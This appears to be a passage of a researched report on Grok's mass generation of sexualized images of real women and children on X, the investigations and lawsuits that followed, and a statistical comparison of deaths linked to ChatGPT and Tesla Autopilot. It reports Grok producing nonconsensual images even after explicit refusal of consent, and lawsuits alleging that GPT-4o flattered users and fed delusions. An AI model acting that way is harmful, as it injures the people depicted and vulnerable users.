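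The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH extrapolated from these counts to the full set of about 4.6 million images. The Guardian reported that a doctoral student at Trinity College Dublin read about 500 posts.

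Neither Bouchaud nor the press accounts of the other estimates give a margin of error. The last column shows the margin for each sample size at the 95% confidence level, assuming the sample was random.

| Estimate | Period | Result | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing | ±0.7 points |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour | None, if she counted every image |
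| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualized women | ±0.1 points |
| CCDH, everyone | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or 3.0 million, were sexualized | ±0.7 points, or about 30,000 images |
| CCDH, children | 29 December to 8 January | 0.5%, or about 23,300, showed sexualized children | About 19,000 to 28,000 images |
| Trinity student | Not given | Nearly three-quarters of posts sought nonconsensual edits of real women or minors | ±4 points |

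Only CCDH is known to have sampled at random. In every case, the choice of definition matters much more than these margins. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, in sexual positions, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The 3 million figure is not a count of victims, because that definition is based on what a picture shows and would include one that a man requested of himself in a bikini as a joke. The newspaper's model may have missed some images and wrongly flagged others, and the newspaper's sample covered only 1 to 7 January.

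The two large estimates are nevertheless close. CCDH estimated almost 2 million images showing women over eleven days, and the newspaper estimated at least 1.8 million over nine. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH because of this dispute can rely on the newspaper's figure instead.

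The figure for children is less certain because it depends on guessing ages from altered pictures. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger, but when he looked through these himself, he found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing. Some of the 30 showed children who looked younger than five. They make up 0.15% of his sample, less than a third of CCDH's share. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the evidence because the number is an estimate and a court might not class every image behind it as abuse material.

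Both large estimates came out on 22 January, two days after Altman's reply. When he wrote it, the best-known figure was Oh's hourly count, which was 84 times the combined rate of five leading deepfake websites.

### What Musk, X and xAI did

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 January | Musk writes that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini |
| By 5 January | X says that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it |
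| 6 January | X's head of product announces record engagement, without mentioning the images |
| 8 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 January | Musk says Britain's government wants "any excuse for censorship" |
| 14 January | Musk says he knows of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Later that day, X bars requests to its Grok account for real people in revealing clothing |
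| By 19 March | xAI limits image generation on Grok's own website and app to paying subscribers |

During the first days of the outcry, xAI answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

Musk's 14 January statement was narrow. Most of the pictures of children that researchers had described showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes, which he could say was not nudity. But a week earlier, Wired had reported on about 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app. AI Forensics judged that nearly a tenth of them showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. Musk may not have read the article, but his company had good reason to look into it before he said anything about zero.

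The limit of 8 January applied only to requests made by tagging Grok's account. Everyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X and the separate website and app. Critics objected that X was now selling access to the tool. Charging makes abusers easier to identify but doesn't stop the abuse.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The changes greatly reduced how many images Grok posted on X. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This suggests that X had restricted particular garments rather than sexualized images of real people. The new rule did not cover the website or app, where users could still make sexual content privately.

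X was also slow to remove images already on the platform. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

InternetUA reports that when Reuters journalists tested Grok in February, it produced sexualized images of people even after the journalists said those people had not consented. This is a serious failure because the lack of consent was explicit. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hosting existing images is a different fault from generating new ones, but both can harm the people shown.

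### Countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February. Malaysia suspended it on 11 January and lifted the suspension on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, when xAI promised to remove certain tools.

All three blocks were short, and each country accepted the company's changes or promises. Since Grok's website and app were still producing sexual images of real people in February, these governments may have accepted them too early. But they got a response from xAI within weeks, while the slower investigations elsewhere have so far produced few formal results.

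### The British and European investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the danger of illegal content and protected its users from it. In February it said it could not legally include xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power over image creation by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore examine how the pictures spread on X, but not how xAI built the software that made them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigations into both companies.

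By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, a problem X then fixed. Ofcom then dropped, at least for now, the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, to concentrate on illegal content such as intimate images and child abuse material. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

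The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the central question as whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions in the EU. The evidence against X is strong. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She finds that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports, though X could argue that it is a separate service. The case was still undecided when she wrote on 3 December.

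The episode also helped to produce a new law. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not sell an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The law therefore covers the maker of the software, which Ofcom could not reach. Enforcement may be patchy at first, as 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper way to carry it out (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

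Individual European countries have acted too. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February in an investigation that also covers Holocaust denial and the manipulation of algorithms. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not appear. Irish police had 244 investigations into images from Grok by early March, and about half concerned child abuse material.

Canada's privacy commissioner has already reached a conclusion. On 11 June the commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

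### California and the other US states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Two states have since sued Musk's companies, and the city of Baltimore sued xAI in March under consumer protection rules.

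xAI has fought back in Minnesota, where it sued to block a state law against "nudify" apps. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is critical of both sides. It argues that lawmakers had drafted the law too broadly, but its headline is about a judge who wanted to know why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent.

### The private lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She says Grok users made sexualized images from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there. In August it was still asking a federal court to let that suit go ahead, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The dispute has so far been largely about where to argue the case. St. Clair accepted the terms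 as a user of the service, but Grok users can also make images of people who never accepted them.

A group of women has brought a proposed class action against xAI in California. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge rejected xAI's attempt to make them reveal their names, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable. The court later declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

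Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made of them without their knowledge. Another proposed class action makes the more serious allegation that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and on abusive images Grok itself had generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If true, the fault would lie in how Grok was trained, not only in a missing filter.

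Jess Asato, the British MP whose lawyers studied Grok's instructions, is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. After she criticized Musk and Grok, users made sexualized pictures of her and a video of an assault. She wants a court to order permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making such images of her without her consent. Her lawyers describe the case as the first to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer.

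### How this harm differs from the deaths

Most of the people whose deaths had been linked to ChatGPT by January 2026 had used it themselves, though Suzanne Adams was one exception. Autopilot crashes have also killed people in other cars. But the typical victim of Grok's images was a woman who hadn't used Grok. Following advice like Musk's and staying away from the chatbot couldn't protect her, because a stranger only needed her photograph. Leaving X wouldn't fully protect her either, since anyone could save the photo and upload it to Grok's app.

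Cause is also much easier to establish here than in the suicides linked to ChatGPT. A user wrote a request, Grok made the picture and X published it, often within a single public thread. The hard question in the suicides is whether the person would have died anyway, and no similar question arises about the harm to the woman in the picture.

However, users deliberately requested these images, and X blamed them in its statement in early January. They are certainly to blame, but the effects of X's own changes show how much the product mattered. A determined abuser could have used one of the "nudify" apps that existed long before December 2025. Yet the number of images rose about fourteenfold around the time X added the editing feature and Musk promoted it, then fell sharply once X restricted requests. Bad publicity may explain some of the fall. Even so, most of these users would probably not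 have looked for another tool.

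## Can the two death counts be compared?

The two death counts can't be compared as they stand. Musk's figure of nine for ChatGPT and Altman's figure of more than 50 for Autopilot use different counting rules, cover different lengths of time and ignore how much people use each product. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have died anyway. At the global suicide rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Autopilot's crude death rate per mile is probably lower than the US average, but the difference could disappear after adjusting for safer roads and newer cars. OpenAI and Tesla hold most of the data that could show how many deaths would have occurred without their products.

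### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would count both kinds of death by the same rule. The nine deaths probably behind Musk's figure all happened between February and August 2025, while the 54 probably behind Altman's go back to January 2016. The ChatGPT list includes deaths that a relative, the police or a reporter has publicly connected with the chatbot, but the Autopilot list can include a death because Tesla reported that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, even if nobody blames the system.

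Swapping the rules would change the totals greatly. The closest equivalent of Tesla's rule for ChatGPT would count everyone who died by suicide within, say, a week of using it, probably tens of thousands of people a year. Under the ChatGPT rule, the Autopilot list would exclude crashes like the one in Turlock, where a wrong-way driver hit a Tesla, unless someone publicly blamed Autopilot.

The comparison also requires dividing each death count by exposure, meaning the amount of use. Fifty deaths would make Autopilot far more dangerous than an ordinary car if they occurred over a million miles, but far safer if they occurred over a trillion.

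Finally, the comparison needs an estimate of what would have happened without each product. A driver who switches off Autopilot still has to drive home, while someone who closes ChatGPT may call a friend, search the web or sit alone with the same thoughts. The useful comparison is therefore between each product and its alternative. Ranking the two against each other would tell us little, because driving is dangerous with or without Autopilot.

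### How many ChatGPT users would die by suicide anyway?

OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention reports in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If users died by suicide at that rate, the expected number in a year would be:

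900,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 80,100

The result depends heavily on who the users are. UN News (2025) gives a suicide rate of 4.0 per 100,000 people for the Eastern Mediterranean, the lowest of any region, and KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives 13.7 for the United States in 2024. OpenAI has since raised its claim to 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Weekly users | Suicide rate per 100,000 | Expected suicides a year |
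|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 4.0 (Eastern Mediterranean) | 36,000 |
| 900 million | 8.9 (world) | 80,100 |
| 900 million | 13.7 (United States) | 123,300 |
| 1.2 billion | 8.9 (world) | 106,800 |

Other errors may make some figures too high and others too low. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI may count one person more than once, because its researchers identified logged-in users by account and others by browser cookies. Official suicide figures are probably too low. WHO's *Suicide data* warns that authorities often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent, and that WHO had to model the rates for 97 of the 183 countries it covered.

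The expected number of suicides among ChatGPT users also depends on their age and sex. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages in a study that excluded minors. In the US, people over 80 have the highest suicide rates, and men's rate is nearly four times women's, according to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. The expected number would therefore be lower than the US average implies if users are young, and higher if they are mostly male. Under any of these assumptions, it is still in the tens of thousands or slightly above.

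Because so many deaths would be expected anyway, a list of deaths linked to ChatGPT is weak evidence that it causes them. If one in a hundred of those 80,000 people discussed their intentions with ChatGPT beforehand, their families could find about 800 such conversations a year. Some would contain terrible replies even if no reply ever changed what anyone did.

The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe either. Nine is only about 0.01% of 80,000, but it counts only the deaths that became public, and nobody knows how many ChatGPT caused. If using ChatGPT raised or lowered people's risk of suicide by 1%, about 800 more or fewer of them would die each year. Comparing total deaths with the expected number couldn't reveal an effect that small, because the expected number is uncertain by tens of thousands.

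National suicide trends don't help much in judging whether ChatGPT has caused or prevented deaths. US suicides peaked in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, fell until 2024, then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). The rise is only about 0.5% of the 2022 total, and KFF suggests that the 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and the end of the pandemic may explain the earlier fall.

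### How many users show signs of distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show each of three kinds of warning sign. The third column converts those percentages to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had at about that time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
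| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside mental health experts review them, and looked for matching conversations in real use. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. It did not say how many users its system had flagged by mistake. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, they would make up a third of the 1.2 million. The system would also miss people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

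OpenAI's 0.15% can be roughly compared with a US survey. In 2024, 4.6 million people, about 1.3% of the population, reported having made a suicide plan in the past year, according to Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*. OpenAI's figure is much smaller, but it covers a single week. The two would match if 1.3% of ChatGPT's users planned suicide during a year and each of them showed it in about six different weeks. Six weeks seems rather high, since many people would presumably never tell a chatbot. Perhaps people in distress are especially likely to use ChatGPT, or the system flags too many conversations, or "intent" covers more than a plan.

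At the global suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a week, or roughly one for every 900 users who show explicit signs. Most of these users will therefore survive the week regardless of how ChatGPT replies.

### What is Autopilot's death rate per mile?

In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 54 deaths would be expected over about 4.5 billion miles. If people have driven further than that with Tesla's systems on, their crude death rate is below the US average.

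Teslas have very probably covered more than 4.5 billion miles with driver assistance, worldwide and over a decade, since Tesla says its US customers drive more than 30 billion miles a year *without* FSD. If the true total were 10 billion, for example, the rate would be 0.54 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the national rate.

That comparison is badly biased because drivers use these systems mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. For example, if ordinary driving caused 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on highways and 1.6 elsewhere, and 40% of it was on highways, the overall rate would be 1.20. A system that had no effect on safety, but that people used on highways for 90% of its miles, would have a rate of 0.70 and look 42% safer.

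The next table continues this example with further invented numbers. They show how easily the answer can change, and are not estimates for Tesla.

| Correction | Deaths per 100 million miles with the system | Comparable ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| Same mix of roads | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Newer cars and more careful drivers, together 30% safer | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| One death in five missing from the count | 0.68 | 0.49 |
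| Each death counted once per vehicle in the crash, 1.5 on average | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The last correction favours Tesla. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national total rises by one, but critics could link that death to either car. Since the *Tesla Deaths* database includes crashes in which another driver was at fault, a fair baseline should count deaths the same way. Autopilot looks safer at first, then more dangerous, and slightly safer again after this last correction. Each correction is reasonable, but most can't be measured with public data. We therefore can't tell from Altman's count or a low crude rate whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving.

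### Tesla's safety figures and their critics

Tesla publishes crash rates rather than death rates. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on FSD as "10x safer". Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at the shareholder meeting that November, where Musk showed a chart with the words "85% less crashes". By then Tesla had revised its method to leave out Autopilot. The company now claims on its website that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver.

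Reuters (2026) found a basic error behind the tenfold claim. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national rate covering crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The tenfold advantage fell to about threefold, and two other researchers agreed with his result. If the same correction applied to the newer sevenfold figure, it would fall to a little over twofold.

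Tesla says on its website that it chose the towing data because they match the severity of its major collisions better than two other federal sources, one made up mostly of minor crashes and the other only of fatal ones. That is a sensible reason to use the source, but it doesn't justify including every crash, because those in which airbags deployed are marked in the data.

The remaining threefold advantage still doesn't isolate the software's effect. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. Reuters also points out that Tesla is comparing two groups of human drivers, because a person supervises FSD the whole time. Those drivers can also turn FSD off when the traffic looks difficult.

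Tesla considers its best evidence to be a different comparison, between its cars on FSD and its cars driven manually. This comparison is much stronger because it avoids the airbag error and greatly reduces the problem of car age, since all the cars are Teslas and the company detects their crashes in the same way. Tesla also separates highways from other roads, but the comparison still doesn't solve the problem of drivers choosing when to use FSD. If they take over for an awkward junction in heavy rain, any crash there counts against manual driving.

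Handovers create a similar problem. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD steers badly, the driver grabs the wheel and loses control, and the car hits a wall eight seconds later. Tesla would count this as a manual crash, making FSD look better and manual driving look worse. This may not happen often, since most of the crashes NHTSA studied after Autosteer was accidentally switched off happened within five seconds.

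At least one flaw in the comparison makes FSD's advantage look smaller than it is, because the national crash rate leaves out crashes that are not reported to police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that these make up 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. The effect is probably modest for crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, about four-fifths of all US road deaths in 2024. Researchers told Reuters that this assumes every American vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla at least seven times safer. The estimate also assumes that FSD would reduce deaths by the same share as crashes, but it could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still fail to prevent rare, high-speed ones like those that killed Joshua Brown and Walter Huang.

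Reuters also spoke to nine former Tesla workers who had labelled videos of FSD's driving. Seven would not trust it to drive them, and some described near misses with pedestrians. The workers saw real failures, but Tesla had chosen the clips, so their accounts can't show how often FSD fails.

On 16 June, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, urging it to examine Tesla's claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Most of their statistical objections come from Reuters, so the letter is not independent confirmation. But they added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. This would bias a comparison with national figures. It should have less effect on a comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually, since both lose data in the same way, unless crashes with FSD tend to be more severe.

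Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already uses a better method. It compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes of the same severity in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison is easier for Waymo in one respect, because its taxis have no driver who can switch the system off before a difficult turn.

### The benefits and the people who did not choose the risk

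Tesla claims that fewer people are killed on the road. If its figures were sound, one could subtract the lives saved from the lives lost. OpenAI mostly claims other kinds of benefit. In the statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it says people use ChatGPT "to learn, write, plan, and build". No statistic can determine how much help with homework or work would justify a death. OpenAI also believes that ChatGPT can give people in distress a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professionals. That could save lives, but OpenAI hasn't estimated how many.

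The risks also fall on different people. Most of the people on the ChatGPT list had used it themselves, but Autopilot and FSD put everyone nearby at risk. Stephen Field was driving his own Honda and Martha Avila was at home, and neither had agreed to supervise either system.

Whether the victims chose their risk does not cleanly separate the ChatGPT deaths from the Tesla deaths, though. Adam Raine was 16 and started using ChatGPT for homework, and someone who is becoming psychotic can hardly weigh the danger of a flattering chatbot. Since its 2026 additions, the broadest list also includes many more victims of people who had used ChatGPT.

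Ordinary drivers also kill bystanders, so Tesla's systems should be judged by whether they kill more or fewer bystanders per mile than ordinary drivers do. An overall death rate could obscure this. If driver assistance saved ten people inside Teslas but killed five more pedestrians and other drivers, total deaths would fall, but the five would have been killed by a system that benefited other people. Regulators should therefore ask for separate figures on deaths inside and outside the car.

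### The data that would settle the question about Tesla

Tesla would need to publish the miles people drive with each version of each system, by road type and conditions, and every serious crash that falls under the 30-second rule. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage and the method behind any public safety claim. Tesla already collects much of this data and could publish totals without revealing where anyone drove.

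Even complete records wouldn't solve the problem that drivers choose when to use the system. One solution is to compare crash rates over all miles driven in cars that have FSD, whether or not it is on, with those in similar cars that don't. A crash during a handover would then be counted with the FSD cars. A better solution would be for Tesla to give FSD free to a random group of owners, so that differences between people who buy it and people who don't couldn't explain the result.

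Such a trial would need to be huge because deaths are rare. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, each group would have to drive about 4 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 30 billion miles per group. Counting serious injuries and crashes in which airbags deploy would give a result sooner, but it wouldn't directly measure the effect on deaths.

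### Access to the chat logs of people who died

The most informative records of the ChatGPT-linked deaths are the users' conversations with ChatGPT. Giacomazzo reports that Altman has refused to give researchers these conversations without the consent of the users who died.

The logs that families have released are valuable but unrepresentative, because relatives are most likely to come forward when they find something disturbing. Even a complete collection of logs from people who died would leave out people who wrote similar messages and survived.

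A better study would begin with official death records. A health authority could send the details of everyone in a region who died by suicide to a secure research centre, and OpenAI could match them with ChatGPT accounts. For each person, researchers would find several living users of the same age and sex who had written equally alarming messages. Clinicians who didn't know which users had died would grade ChatGPT's replies. If the users who died had received bad replies more often than the living users, that would be evidence of harm.

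A link between worse replies and later harm would not prove that the replies caused the harm, because the most unwell users may also prompt the worst replies. But ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so two people can write almost the same thing and get quite different answers. Comparing what happened to such people afterwards would come close to an experiment that would be unethical to run. Researchers would need a very large number of conversations to do this.

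Altman's objection about consent is strongest against giving outsiders named people's conversations to read. Those conversations may also describe friends and relatives who never consented. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by working inside a secure system, removing names and exporting only statistics. Asking users for consent in advance would also help, though those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. No arrangement would give researchers every conversation, since some users never logged in and others deleted theirs.

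## Who is legally responsible for such deaths?

In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon in a crash involving Autopilot and made the company liable for about $243 million. Tesla has appealed. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is responsible for any death linked to ChatGPT. At least 20 private suits against OpenAI were public by late 2026, at least 12 of them over a death. Most of the families suing over a death have a harder case to prove than Benavides's family did, because they must show that a chatbot's words contributed to a person's deliberate act.

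### What a plaintiff has to prove

Relatives usually bring a wrongful-death suit, in which they or the dead person's estate seek damages from a party they hold responsible. They have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, but they don't have to prove a crime. The suits against both companies rest mainly on three claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Allegation against Tesla | Allegation against OpenAI |
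|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous | Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads and checked attention poorly | GPT-4o flattered users, imitated empathy and made them dependent |
| Failure to warn | The company did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about | Drivers did not understand the system's limits | Users and parents did not know that ChatGPT could feed delusions or dependence |
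| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Tesla ignored foreseeable misuse | OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable testing |

Even a careful company can be liable for a defective design. In California, plaintiffs can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits. If they make the second argument and show that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the dangers.

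Plaintiffs must also prove causation for each claim. In California, the defect or carelessness must have been a substantial factor in the death, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It generally does not meet that test if the person would have died anyway. It need not be the only cause, but the company can avoid liability if someone else's later act was so unforeseeable that the law treats that act as the real cause.

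### The crash that killed Naibel Benavides

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was nearing the end of a 100-mile commute in his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

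McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled with the plaintiffs separately. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla shared the blame. As Marquette Law School explains, one of their theories was that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, because Tesla had not designed it for surface streets and people had already died using it. Another was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The NTSB had asked Tesla to fix both weaknesses in 2017, so the company could hardly claim in 2019 that the danger was unforeseeable.

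The car's data also helped the plaintiffs. The car had detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space, but it gave no collision alert and its emergency braking did not activate. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous vehicles who testified for the plaintiffs, said she did not know why. Tesla claimed that the car displayed "Cruise control will not brake," but this doesn't fully answer the evidence of a missing collision alert, since the message was about the effect of McGee's foot on the accelerator, not the Tahoe ahead.

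The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and argued that no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. Tesla also owed all of the $200 million the jury awarded in punitive damages.

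Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash. In October 2023, a California jury rejected a claim that a manufacturing defect had made Micah Lee's car leave a highway and hit a tree. Benavides's lawyers had the advantage of not needing to prove that one car had malfunctioned, because they challenged choices Tesla had made for all its cars.

The verdict supports Altman's criticism of Autopilot's design. But the jury could find that a defect contributed to this crash even if Autopilot prevents many others. The two sides also disputed at trial whether it does.

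### Tesla's appeal and its settlements

Tesla turned down a chance to settle for $60 million before the trial, Electrek (2026) reports. After losing, it asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

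Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt "non-standard automotive features". That is a real concern if juries can demand any technology an expert describes, but Cadillac was already using a camera to monitor drivers in its 2018 model, and Tesla's cars already had the map data to recognize different types of road.

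The Washington Legal Foundation, which backs business interests in court, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury punished Tesla even though it found the driver mainly responsible. Those two findings can be consistent, because the percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more. The plaintiffs can answer it with the NTSB's warnings, and Tesla can point out that it told drivers to keep watching the road.

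The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement already set such a limit. If the limit is based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, it would be $129 million, reducing the total bill to about $172 million. Basing it on the plaintiffs' full $129 million would set the limit at $387 million, too high to reduce the award.

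The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in its July update, and no decision appears to have followed.

Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several other suits over fatal crashes. One, settled in September 2025, concerned Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in California in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's truck. Tesla had also settled with Walter Huang's family in April 2024, shortly before a trial. These settlements suggest that Tesla saw some risk in going before a jury, but they don't show whether it would have lost, and they set no precedent for other families to use.

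### California's ruling on the name "Autopilot"

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and Full Self-Driving deceptively. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before suspending sales. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot and by February 2026 had avoided the sales suspension (Claims Journal, 2026).

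A family suing Tesla must prove that the names caused the crash, which the department did not have to do. The ruling would therefore help most where the driver believed the car could drive without supervision. It would help less in a case like Huang's, because he knew from experience that Autopilot could steer him towards the barrier.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 and later amended their complaint to allege that the company had weakened its safeguards against self-harm before Adam died. That allegation could greatly affect damages, because a jury is more likely to punish a company for a deliberate choice than for an oversight.

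Lawyers filed seven more suits that November and a week later asked a court to coordinate them with the Raines' case. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February and covered twelve cases. Seven concern the deaths of Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti, Suzanne Adams and Austin Gordon. The plaintiffs in the other five survived.

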